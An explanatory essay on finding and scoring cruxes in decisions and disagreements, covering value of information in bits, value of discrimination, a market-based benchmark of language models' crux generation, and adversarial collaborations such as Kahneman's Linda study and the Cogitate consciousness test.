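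The effect can be much smaller than this. In McNamee and Celona's bidding example, knowing both the rival's bid and the company's own cost is worth $51,300, while the separate values add up to $50,000. The combined value can also be less than the sum, for instance when two sources would give you the same information. With many claims you can't test every combination, so it makes sense to start with claims that could fail for the same reason and claims that back each other up. McNamee and Celona vary linked quantities together, such as price growth for all the diagnostics company's products, because the same pressure on medical spending would affect them all.

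An incomplete list of options is a more serious problem, because no calculation can reveal what is missing. Suppose there is a third option that pays 50 whatever happens to C or the economy. It is worth less than B, so you should still choose B for now, but adding it changes what you should investigate. If you learned that D was false, B would be worth only 25 and you would switch to the new option, so knowing D is now worth 12.5 instead of nothing. The value of knowing C also rises, from 15 to 20.

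For some decisions, finding the options is most of the work. In the LessWrong post *Value of Information*, a graduate student in operations research writes that choosing a career is more like a search, in which specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. Howard and Matheson write that most of the effort in a real decision analysis goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results. They say that confusing decision analysis with decision trees is like confusing surgery with the scalpel.

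You can also miss a crux by making a range too narrow. Suppose the payoff of 100 if C is true is itself a guess, and B remains the better choice as long as that payoff is above 70. If you give the payoff a range of 80 to 120, no value in the range changes the decision, so you would cross it off the list. A range of 60 to 140 includes values below 70, which would change the decision.

People often set ranges too narrow because, as McNamee and Celona note, they are generally overconfident about how well they know things. Base values can also be wrong, especially when they come from an optimistic business plan. Even perfectly judged 10%-to-90% ranges leave out the true value one time in five, so in an analysis with ten uncertain quantities, about two will probably fall outside their ranges. It therefore helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change, and then ask how surprised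 you would be to see it.

### Asking what would change an everyday decision

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website, recommends a quicker method than a tornado chart for everyday decisions. If a task will take an hour or more, he thinks it is often worth spending a minute or two asking whether it is the best use of that time and what would change your mind. Two minutes of thought break even if they save the whole hour one time in thirty.

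In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Arnold (2024) starts with his goal and at least two plans that he really believes in. With only one plan, he might predict that it will go "pretty well" and carry on, because he has nothing to compare it with. He then looks for facts that would make him prefer one plan over another, tries to reduce his uncertainty about those facts, and chooses a plan.

To find his threshold, he tries extreme values and works inwards. He might expect a project to take a month. He wouldn't do it if it took a year, and probably wouldn't if it took six months. If it took three, his decision might depend on how good the alternative was. He can do the same with the number of people who will use the result. This gives him only a rough range for the threshold, but that is enough if his expectation is well outside it.

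The last step is to make a quick prediction about the crux. Arnold records his on Fatebook, a website that stores predictions with their probabilities and sends reminders to check them. He used to start with things that were easy to observe and related to the project. He now starts with what would change his decision, even if it is vague, and then makes it more precise. If he can't find anything to measure, he predicts whether he will think in a year that the decision was clearly correct. He includes "clearly" because otherwise the answer is usually "maybe".

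Arnold gives the example of a planning workshop he ran with a colleague. Ten days before it, the two wrote down predictions. The colleague's predictions were about the participants, such as whether any of them would set a ten-minute timer in the six months after the workshop to brainstorm about a problem. That is a reasonable sign of success, but it wasn't a crux for Arnold, who expected the first workshop to have plenty of problems. He was deciding whether to continue the project, and that depended more on whether people would pay for it and his boss would support it.

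After noticing this, he made the price people would pay the main question on the feedback form and planned a sign-up form to measure demand for future workshops. He also included some classes he was less sure about, since the aim was now to learn which parts needed work. His colleague thought funding would be easy to get and worried more about whether the training would change what people did, so they had different cruxes for the same project.

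Arnold offers little evidence that the practice improves decisions. When he published the essay, he wrote that he hadn't yet done the work to clearly demonstrate its value, and that fewer than half of the techniques that had seemed promising to him turned out well. About three months later, he reported that he had used nearly all of his planning techniques in the previous week, though he had earlier given most of them a low chance of lasting. That shows he found them usable, but he could have kept using them without making better decisions.

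When he reviewed the habit a year later, he began by thinking that he hadn't turned it into a clearly useful skill. Then he tried it on a current project and realised that, by default, nobody would be using the result in a year. That led him to think about what would have to happen for people to use it. He still wasn't sure that becoming fluent was worth the effort, or that recording predictions added much to imagining how a plan might fail. He has since advised people to learn to find cruxes first and worry about recording predictions later.

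It seems right to ask what would change a decision before starting to record predictions, because asking takes a minute and can help immediately. Recorded predictions help mainly by showing over time how accurate your guesses are, which requires making many predictions and checking them. Predictions about your own work can also affect it, since someone who gives a project a 20% chance of success may not try as hard.

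## Scoring a candidate crux by how far its answer would move beliefs

The calculations for a decision require options and payoffs, and forecasters often have neither. An economist may want to know whether a recession will occur in the next two years, and what to watch in the meantime, without having a decision to make. She can still score a candidate crux by how much its answer would reduce her uncertainty about the ultimate question. This is the other meaning of value of information (VOI), and it is usually measured in bits instead of dollars.

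### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question to which someone gives a credence of p, it is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the credence is 50%. It falls to 0.72 bits at 20%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero when the person is certain.

The VOI of a crux is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

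VOI = H(p) − q × H(p1) − (1 − q) × H(p0)

- p is the person's present credence in the ultimate question.
- q is the probability that the crux resolves yes.
- p1 is their credence in the ultimate question after a yes.
- p0 is their credence in it after a no.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100. The crux is whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

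| | Probability | Credence in catastrophe | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 20% | 0.722 |
| After a yes | 35% | 28% | 0.855 |
| After a no | 65% | 15.7% | 0.627 |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707 bits, so the VOI is 0.015 bits. A yes would leave this person less certain than before, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. But the average entropy over both answers can never be higher than the current entropy, so VOI is never negative.

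A forecaster can estimate any three of the four numbers and calculate the fourth, because a present credence has to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants for p, q and p1 and calculated p0.

A candidate crux can also have no value. FRI's *adversarial collab*, the published data from the same study, includes the example of a forecaster called Eve, who puts the risk at 3%. She thinks a question about AI and cyberattacks is 15% likely to resolve yes, but her credence would stay at 3% either way, so the question's VOI for her is zero.

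You can reach the same figures by scoring each answer separately. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a credence has moved. For a move from p to p′, it is:

KL = p′ log(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

This measure is zero if the credence stays the same and positive if the credence moves in either direction. In FRI's example, it is 0.026 bits for a yes answer and 0.009 bits for a no. Weighted by the probabilities of those answers, 35% and 65%, these average 0.015 bits, which equals the VOI.

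VOI scores from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same logarithm base. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms and give the VOI in this example as 0.0045. Multiplying by 3.32 converts that to 0.015 bits, and with natural logarithms it would be 0.010. The best language model in a study described below scored 0.016 bits, which is almost equal to the VOI in this example, even though the reported figures differ by more than a factor of three.

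### Percent of maximum

The most informative crux possible would reveal the answer to the ultimate question. It would reduce the entropy to zero, so no crux can score higher than H(p). Dividing a crux's score by H(p) gives its percent of maximum, which doesn't depend on the units. In FRI's example, this is 0.015 / 0.722, or about 2%.

The percentage is useful for comparing people who start far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two cruxes, one for a worried person and one for a sceptic:

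| | Credence now | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no | VOI (bits) | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.042 | about 5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.008 | about 9.5% |

The worried person's crux would remove more than five times as many bits of uncertainty as the sceptic's. But the sceptic starts with only 0.08 bits, and the sceptic's crux would remove a larger share of them. Anyone who ranked cruxes by bits alone would conclude that sceptics have hardly any cruxes.

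Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. KL divergence only partly achieves this. It scores the second rise about nine times as high as the first (0.0048 bits against 0.0006), whereas squaring the change in percentage points would score it 900 times as high. The first rise scores higher only when each score is taken as a share of the maximum possible from its starting probability (4.9% against 0.8%).

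### Red flags and the limit on expected updates

A red flag is an event that would greatly raise someone's estimate of a risk, however unlikely the event is. It can have a low VOI because VOI weights each change of mind by its probability. Suppose the person at 20% would jump to 60% after a certain event, but gives it only a one in a thousand chance. The jump would be worth 0.55 bits, but its expected value is only about 0.0006 bits. FRI's crux would move her by eight points at most, but its VOI is 27 times as high. The red flag would need a probability of about 2.6% to have the same VOI.

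Some other measures, such as the likelihood ratio, rank these two the opposite way. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a yes if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of a yes if it isn't. It is 6 for the red flag and about 1.6 for FRI's crux, but it doesn't account for how rarely the red flag would occur.

Red flags are still worth writing down, even when their VOI is low. You shouldn't expect to learn much by waiting for such an event, but if it happened, it would be a good reason to change your mind. Listing red flags in advance makes them harder to explain away afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues also collected green flags, which would make people much less worried.

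Two people may disagree about how likely a red flag is. If her friend thinks the same event is 20% likely, he will expect her to learn 0.11 bits from it, 200 times what she expects to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate this version of VOI, combining one group's conditional credences with the other group's probability for the crux. They suggest a large difference between the two rankings is an opportunity for a bet.

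Someone whose credence is 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1% or higher. If the chance were 20%, those cases alone would contribute at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to the average of the later credences, which should equal the present 0.1%. Even a 10% chance is possible only if the credence falls to zero in every other case. In general, the chance of rising from p to a higher level t or above is at most p / t.

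One participant in FRI's study noticed that their forecasts broke this rule. The forecaster had started with a risk of 0.000001%, then guessed on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. The forecaster then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold. The rule doesn't determine which figure is right, though, so the forecaster could also have kept the original one and accepted that a rise was less likely.

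### When a belief moves but the choice doesn't

The score in bits can disagree with the decision-based value from the previous section. The example there compared a sure payoff of 40 with an option worth 100 if a claim was true and 10 if it was false, which gave a decision threshold of one third. Suppose someone's credence in that claim is 20%, and a crux would move it to 28% or 15.7%. Both figures are below the threshold, so she will take the sure payoff either way, and the crux has no decision-based value even though it scores 0.015 bits.

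For someone at 34%, a question equally likely to move him to 32% or 36% is worth only 0.0013 bits. But at 32% he would switch to the sure payoff, so the answer improves his average result by 0.6.

Bits also don't measure the stakes. If the chance of a serious fire in your house tonight is one in 100,000, a smoke alarm that is never wrong gives you about 0.0002 bits a night. If its warning would prevent £200,000 of harm, the alarm is worth £2 a night. For a definite decision, the better measure is how much the crux's answer is expected to improve it. The expected value of perfect information about the ultimate question is an upper limit on that improvement. Bits are more useful when the decision is still unknown, or when many people will use the answer for different purposes.

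A high VOI also doesn't mean that bringing about the welcome answer would help. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their credence "conditional on this question resolving positively", which could mean considering the effect of the event alone or everything the event would tell them about the world. The researchers think most participants answered in the second sense. For example, strict rules on AI might reduce the risk, but a government that passes them may have been alarmed by what AI had started to do. A forecaster could therefore support the rules and still become more worried on hearing that they had passed.

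### Value of discrimination

VOI is about one person's uncertainty. For two people who disagree, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much an answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between their beliefs.

They measure the gap with KL divergence taken both ways. This adds what Alice would gain in accuracy by adopting Bob's view, if Bob is right, to what Bob would gain by adopting hers, if she is right. For credences a and b, the sum simplifies to:

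D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The log-odds of a are log(a / (1 − a)), here to base 2. VOD is the gap now minus the expected gap after the answer:

VOD = D(a, b) − w × D(a1, b1) − (1 − w) × D(a0, b0)

As before, 1 marks a credence after a yes and 0 marks one after a no. The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so w is a compromise between their probabilities. To calculate it, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability.

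In the report's example, Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks it is 40%. The crux is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Alice gives this a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, but they almost agree about what it would mean:

| | Alice | Bob | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 40% | 2.36 |
| After a yes | 90% | 90% | 0 |
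| After a no | about 0.1% | about 0.7% | 0.017 |

Their odds on a yes are 0.0101 and 0.786. The square root of the product gives odds of 0.089, or a probability of about 8%. The expected gap after the answer is therefore 0.92 × 0.017 = 0.016 bits, and the VOD is 2.34 bits. The VOD would reach its maximum, the present gap, if the answer left them in complete agreement. This crux achieves 99.3% of that maximum.

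The uniforms example from the first section scores 100% because the two people shared both conditional credences. So a double crux in its graded form is the limiting case of high VOD.

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux. The two sides can converge without meeting in the middle, since both may move in the same direction, one further than the other. The best convergent crux in FRI's study was mostly of this kind, because a "no" would make the worried participants somewhat less worried and hardly affect the sceptics.

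If VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether a dam will fail in the next fifty years. She thinks it is 30% likely, and he thinks it is 1% likely. The crux is whether the company's engineers will halve their own estimate of the risk, which she thinks is 20% likely and he thinks is 5% likely. If they do, she will fall to 15%, and if they don't, she will rise to 33.75%. He doesn't trust the engineers, so he will stay at 1% either way.

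The gap is now 1.57 bits. It would shrink to 0.58 after a yes and grow to 1.85 after a no. The compromise probability of a yes is about 10%, so the expected gap is 1.72 bits and the VOD is about minus 10% of the maximum. Using her own 20% instead would still give a negative VOD, because the expected gap would be 1.60 bits, slightly larger than it is now.

That is true of any crux that only one of the two people has. The expected gap on this measure can't shrink by the probabilities of the person who would move. The dam question is still worth settling for her own sake, since it has a positive VOI for her, but it is a poor choice for ending the argument. VOD also measures only agreement, so a question can score just as well when it leads two people to converge on a wrong answer.

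### Scoring cruxes with market prices

All these scores depend on what people say they would believe after learning an answer, and they may be wrong about that. One alternative is to look at how beliefs move when real answers arrive. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) does this with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. If a contract that pays $1 for a yes costs 24 cents, the bettors collectively put the probability of a yes at about 24%.

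The benchmark tests how well language models can find cruxes. It works like this:

1. A model receives an ultimate question from the market and up to ten news articles from before a chosen 30-day window. It can't search the web. It writes one crux that should resolve within the window.
2. A second model searches the news to decide whether the crux resolved yes or no, and when. A third model checks the time.
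3. The researchers average the market price over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it. The KL divergence between the two averages is the score for that crux. If the second model can't resolve the crux, the score is zero.
4. The model's final score is its average over all the questions.

Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets. They removed those about sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with those that were short-lived or had little trading, and ended up with 293 questions. All the windows begin in September 2025 or later, so that the eight models they tested couldn't have learned the answers in training. The results therefore cover only models released by early 2026. People who checked a sample of the resolutions by hand agreed with the automatic process 92.6% of the time.

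The VOI formula needs the credence after a yes and the credence after a no, but only one of them can be observed. It also needs q, which nobody observes. Scoring each crux by the KL divergence for the answer that occurred avoids both problems. VOI is the average of the two KL divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is. If yes answers are 35% likely, about 35% of the answers over many cruxes will be yes, so averaging the scores for the answers that occurred will give the right result. This works only if prices don't drift predictably up or down, and Dai and colleagues found that, on average, the price after a resolution matched the price before it.

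However, a single score isn't the VOI of that crux. In FRI's example, the observer would record either 0.026 or 0.009 bits, never the true VOI of 0.015 bits, so only the average over many cruxes is meaningful.

The change in entropy has the same average as KL divergence, but it is noisier for small moves. In FRI's example it would be minus 0.134 bits after a yes and plus 0.095 after a no. It can also give important news a negative score. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%. The change in entropy is minus 0.53 bits, as if people had lost information, while the KL divergence is plus 0.74.

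### How well the models did

| | Average score (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
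| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

The random-timing baseline is the average score a crux would get if it resolved at an arbitrary hour in the window. It is above zero because prices are always moving a little, and KL divergence is positive for any movement. The best model scored a little more than twice this baseline. Only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin, without correcting for the fact that eight were tested.

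The last row shows the score for picking the largest price movement in each window after the fact. It is eight times the best model's score, but no model could reach it, because some of those movements were noise and others were unforeseeable.

Scores rose with general ability, correlating at 0.90 with an index that combines more than 50 other benchmarks. They also correlated with how accurately each model forecast the same 293 questions (0.76 or 0.85, depending on the measure of accuracy). With only eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, the results show that much better models find better cruxes, but they do little to distinguish models of similar ability, whose intervals overlap almost completely.

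### How wording decides the score

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket users bet on whether any of them would be returned by 31 December. On 25 October, French authorities announced that they had arrested two suspects. The price rose from about 24% to about 43%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated nearly the same crux, but Claude's scored about 60 times as much. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect by the middle of November. It resolved with the announcement and scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted, and that crux scored 0.002 bits.

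Two weaker models asked whether the police would recover a jewel, or whether one would appear for sale. Neither happened in time, and both cruxes scored 0.0002 bits. Recovering a jewel would have been far more informative than an arrest, so these questions were closer to red flags. The prompt also ruled out repeating the ultimate question with an earlier deadline, and asking whether the police would recover a jewel comes close to that.

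Differences like this are common. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both included a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. 24% of very similar pairs received different answers.

The charges would have told someone who had missed the news of the arrests at least as much as the arrests themselves. The score is sensitive to timing because it measures what an answer adds to what traders already know. That suits a forecaster who wants an early warning, but a difference of four days hardly matters to someone trying to understand what a disagreement depends on.

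### Did the crux move the price?

The method's main weakness is that it credits the crux with any price movement around the time it resolved, though other news that day may have contributed. Averaging over 293 questions reduces random noise but doesn't remove this problem, because newsworthy events often happen around the same time.

A second, more extreme example from Dai and colleagues concerns the K-pop group NewJeans, which had spent a year in a contract dispute with its label. The market question was whether the group would perform again in 2025, and the price jumped on 12 November on news that it would return. Llama 3.3 70B's crux was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. It scored 0.50 bits, the joint highest for that question, but an announcement that the group was splitting up would also have resolved it as a yes. The price jumped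 because of the statement's content, and someone who knew only that the answer to the crux was yes would have learned very little.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had generated a more sensible question, whether there would be an official announcement of new group activities such as a release or a performance. No announcement had been made by the end of November, and this crux scored 0.0007 bits.

Cruxes that resolve no have a related problem. In 64% of cases, the answer was no only because nothing had happened by the deadline. Bettors can anticipate this, so the price may adjust gradually over the month, but the benchmark measures only the change from the day before the deadline to the day after. A good crux of this kind may therefore score close to zero.

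The ranking also depends on the choice of estimator. KL divergence and the change in entropy would give the same ranking with enough data, but with 293 questions, switching from KL divergence to the change in entropy moves GPT-3.5 Turbo from last place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from third to sixth. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with both.

Dai and colleagues also compared the answers to the cruxes with the final outcomes. When the ultimate question resolved yes, 32% of the cruxes had resolved yes, compared with 30% when it resolved no. That difference is small enough to be chance. The comparison is rough because it treats every yes on a crux as evidence for a yes on the ultimate question, so a good crux where a yes makes the ultimate question less likely to resolve yes would count against the model that wrote it. But for the three best models the difference was 11 to 12 points, and for the other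 five it was close to zero or negative.

A further test avoids the attribution problem because it doesn't use price movements. Three other language models forecast each ultimate question, first without a crux and then with one model's crux and the crux's eventual answer. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, given with their answers, improved the forecasters' score from 0.198 to 0.176. The forecasters also got better at giving higher probabilities to questions that resolved yes than to those that resolved no.

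In real life, nobody would know the answer to the crux so early, so the test shows only how useful the answer would be. Models with higher benchmark scores generally helped the forecasters more (a correlation of 0.65 with the Brier score). GPT-5.4 came third on the benchmark, but its cruxes improved the Brier score only modestly. Many of its high-scoring cruxes asked whether someone would announce or express an intention to do something, and announcements can move a market even when they are weak evidence of what will eventually happen.

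## Turning a crux into a test that both sides accept

Two people can agree that a claim is their double crux and still be unable to settle it, because they haven't said what would count as an answer. To operationalise the claim, they have to restate it as a question that someone can resolve. That means fixing four things in advance:

1. The measure: what someone will count, and where.
2. The date on which they will look at it.
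3. The judge, who announces the answer.
4. The doubtful cases, such as missing data or a result too small to matter.

Each side then writes down how far every possible result would move its credence.

### Two bad wordings and a better one

The supporter and the opponent of school uniforms disagree about whether uniforms reduce bullying. They might begin with the claim "Bullying will fall in schools that introduce uniforms." It has no date and no measure, so the supporter can say she was right after one good term at one school, and the opponent can keep waiting for the figures to rise. They may also mean different things by "bullying."

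Suppose they try again with "Hillside School will record fewer bullying incidents in the year after it introduces uniforms than in the year before." Anyone can check this in the school's incident book, but it is no longer a crux for either of them. A head teacher who brings in uniforms to stop bullying may also tell staff to report more of it, so the recorded number could rise while bullying falls. The number could also fall because two bullies moved away. So a lower number would not change his mind, and a higher one would not change hers.

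A usable version needs more detail. Forty schools that want uniforms draw lots, and twenty introduce them this September while the others wait a year. The following June, pupils in all forty say in an anonymous survey whether other pupils hit, threatened or deliberately excluded them at least twice in the past month. The test is whether the share who say yes is at least 10% lower, on average, in the schools with uniforms (18% instead of 20%, for example). A statistician whom both sides trust, and who doesn't know which schools have uniforms, judges the result. A school that abandons its uniform halfway through still counts in its original group. If fewer than 60% of pupils answer, the test is void.

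This version is expensive, and it covers only one year in schools that wanted uniforms. A detail as small as the difference between an arrest and a charge in the Louvre example could still decide the answer. But both people would now have to take the result seriously.

### Writing down the updates

She is 60% confident that uniforms reduce bullying, and he is 20% confident. Suppose they agree about how good the survey is. If uniforms do reduce bullying, both think there is a 60% chance that the survey will show a fall of at least 10% and a 5% chance that it will show a rise that large. If uniforms don't, they put those chances at 10% and 30%. Bayes' rule then gives their commitments:

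| Bullying in schools with uniforms | Her probability for this result | Her credence afterwards | His probability for this result | His credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% lower | 40% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Less than 10% different | 45% | 47% | 55% | 13% |
| At least 10% higher | 15% | 20% | 25% | 4% |

Every result would narrow the 40-point gap between them, though none would close it. People are most likely to leave out the middle row. Both think that result is the most probable, and without a written commitment she would be tempted to call it a draw, although by her own reasoning it should lower her confidence by 13 points.

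They should also write down what they would say if the result went against them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found out why this is hard when he and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were both studying. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he says he would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes she would have a plausible explanation of why it fitted her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his view.

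Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, you reason forwards from your theory, and it is hard to think of an extra complication that would rescue it from a good test, so you provisionally accept that the test is fair. Once you know the result, you can work backwards to a slightly altered theory that fits it, which is much easier. Kahneman thinks people do this in good faith, believing their only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment proved nothing.

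### Kahneman's proposal

Kahneman disliked the usual form of scientific controversy, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and both attack the weakest argument they can find. He proposed adversarial collaboration instead, in which the opponents do the research together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried it and published a protocol. Its main rules are:

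- A colleague whom both sides trust acts as arbiter, settles disagreements, and collects and controls the data.
- The two sides design the first study together. They look for results that would change their minds at least to some extent and say how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter keeps a record.
- Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more.
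- They publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other.

They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

The dispute was about a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. When researchers ask one group how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and another group how many are "bank tellers and feminists", the second group tends to give a higher number. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda matched a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them took "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone who was either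 a bank teller or a feminist, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other.

Hertwig suggested the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out his reading of "and". He predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. The average estimates were:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
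|---|---|---|---|
| Other categories to estimate | One | None | Five |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction came true in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the extra category, high school teachers, and the error disappeared with "and are" but not with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman replied that people reason more analytically about a category on its own, and proposed adding several others, which brought the error back. Both men had also expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to eliminate the error, but it still occurred in the first experiment.

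Neither gave up his theory. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, and Hertwig wrote that it was too early to say so. But Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people overcame the stereotype under some conditions. They had also discovered that the other categories mattered, which none of the three had expected.

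Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark later co-founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which uses this method to help researchers resolve disputes, according to Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*. In their version, each side first restates the other's position until the other accepts it as fair, much as Tyre's facilitator begins by asking "Have I understood your point?" The two sides then agree on what data would be decisive, let a neutral umpire handle the data, and publish the results together, whoever turns out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute later applied the approach to AI risk.

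Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) note in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that there is much enthusiasm for the method in principle. But Replication Index (2026) objects in *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* that such projects are still rare and that their discussion sections are often indecisive.

### Are conservatives more rigid?

In one collaboration on politics, the sides agreed on nearly everything except how large a result had to be to count. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are about equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

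The team first had to agree on a measure. They listed 44 that other researchers had used and dropped those that any member considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. They then tested 26 pairs of political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. One statement in a pair might be that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other that state economies do better under Republican governors.

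The two main studies had 6,181 participants in total. Participants rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read that university research supported the statements, and rated them again. The team preregistered both studies by filing its hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. A moderator who had not led work supporting any of the three views analysed the data.

In the first study, conservatives moved 17.7 points towards the evidence and liberals moved 20.4. In the second, conservatives moved 12.8 points and liberals 14.7. In the combined data, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme moved between 1.0 and 1.5 points less. Conservative opinions on specific issues made no significant difference.

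Everyone on the team accepted these numbers. They agreed that moderates were the least rigid, that the far right was the most rigid if any group was, and that the differences were probably too small to matter in practice. But they also wrote that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are equal could each take the results as reasonably strong support for their view.

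The team deliberately set no smallest difference that would count, explaining that any cut-off would have been arbitrary and that earlier studies offered no suitable benchmark. That is a real difficulty, but leaving the threshold open let researchers on either side avoid conceding. With more than 6,000 people, a difference of one point on a scale from −100 to 100 is statistically significant, so the data would almost certainly contradict the claim that the two sides are exactly equal but could hardly contradict the claim that they are roughly equal. Even without a common cut-off, each researcher could have filled in a table like the one for uniforms, with a row for a difference of one or two points.

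Their agreement on the measure also narrowed the findings, which apply only to changing one's mind in response to evidence. Someone who prefers one of the other 43 measures can ignore the results.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of 12 laboratories, set criteria for passing and failing when it tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), you become conscious of something when your brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

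Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023) before the consortium presented any results. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the findings in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 of them, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

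| | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what you see | At the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly distinguished which way a face was turned |
| Activity while a picture is visible | Continues at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of the 655 at the front showed both bursts |
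| Links between areas | Sustained synchrony within the back | Brief synchrony between the front and areas that respond to faces or objects | The preregistered measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one found brief links to the front |

The criteria were fairly lenient. IIT passed on duration, for example, although only a small share of the electrodes behaved as predicted. Activity showing which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, even when the picture stayed on longer. But each theory still failed a test its supporters had agreed was important. IIT's most serious failure was the missing synchrony, and GNWT's was the missing burst when the picture disappeared. The consortium declined to name a winner, and Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the result "effectively a draw".

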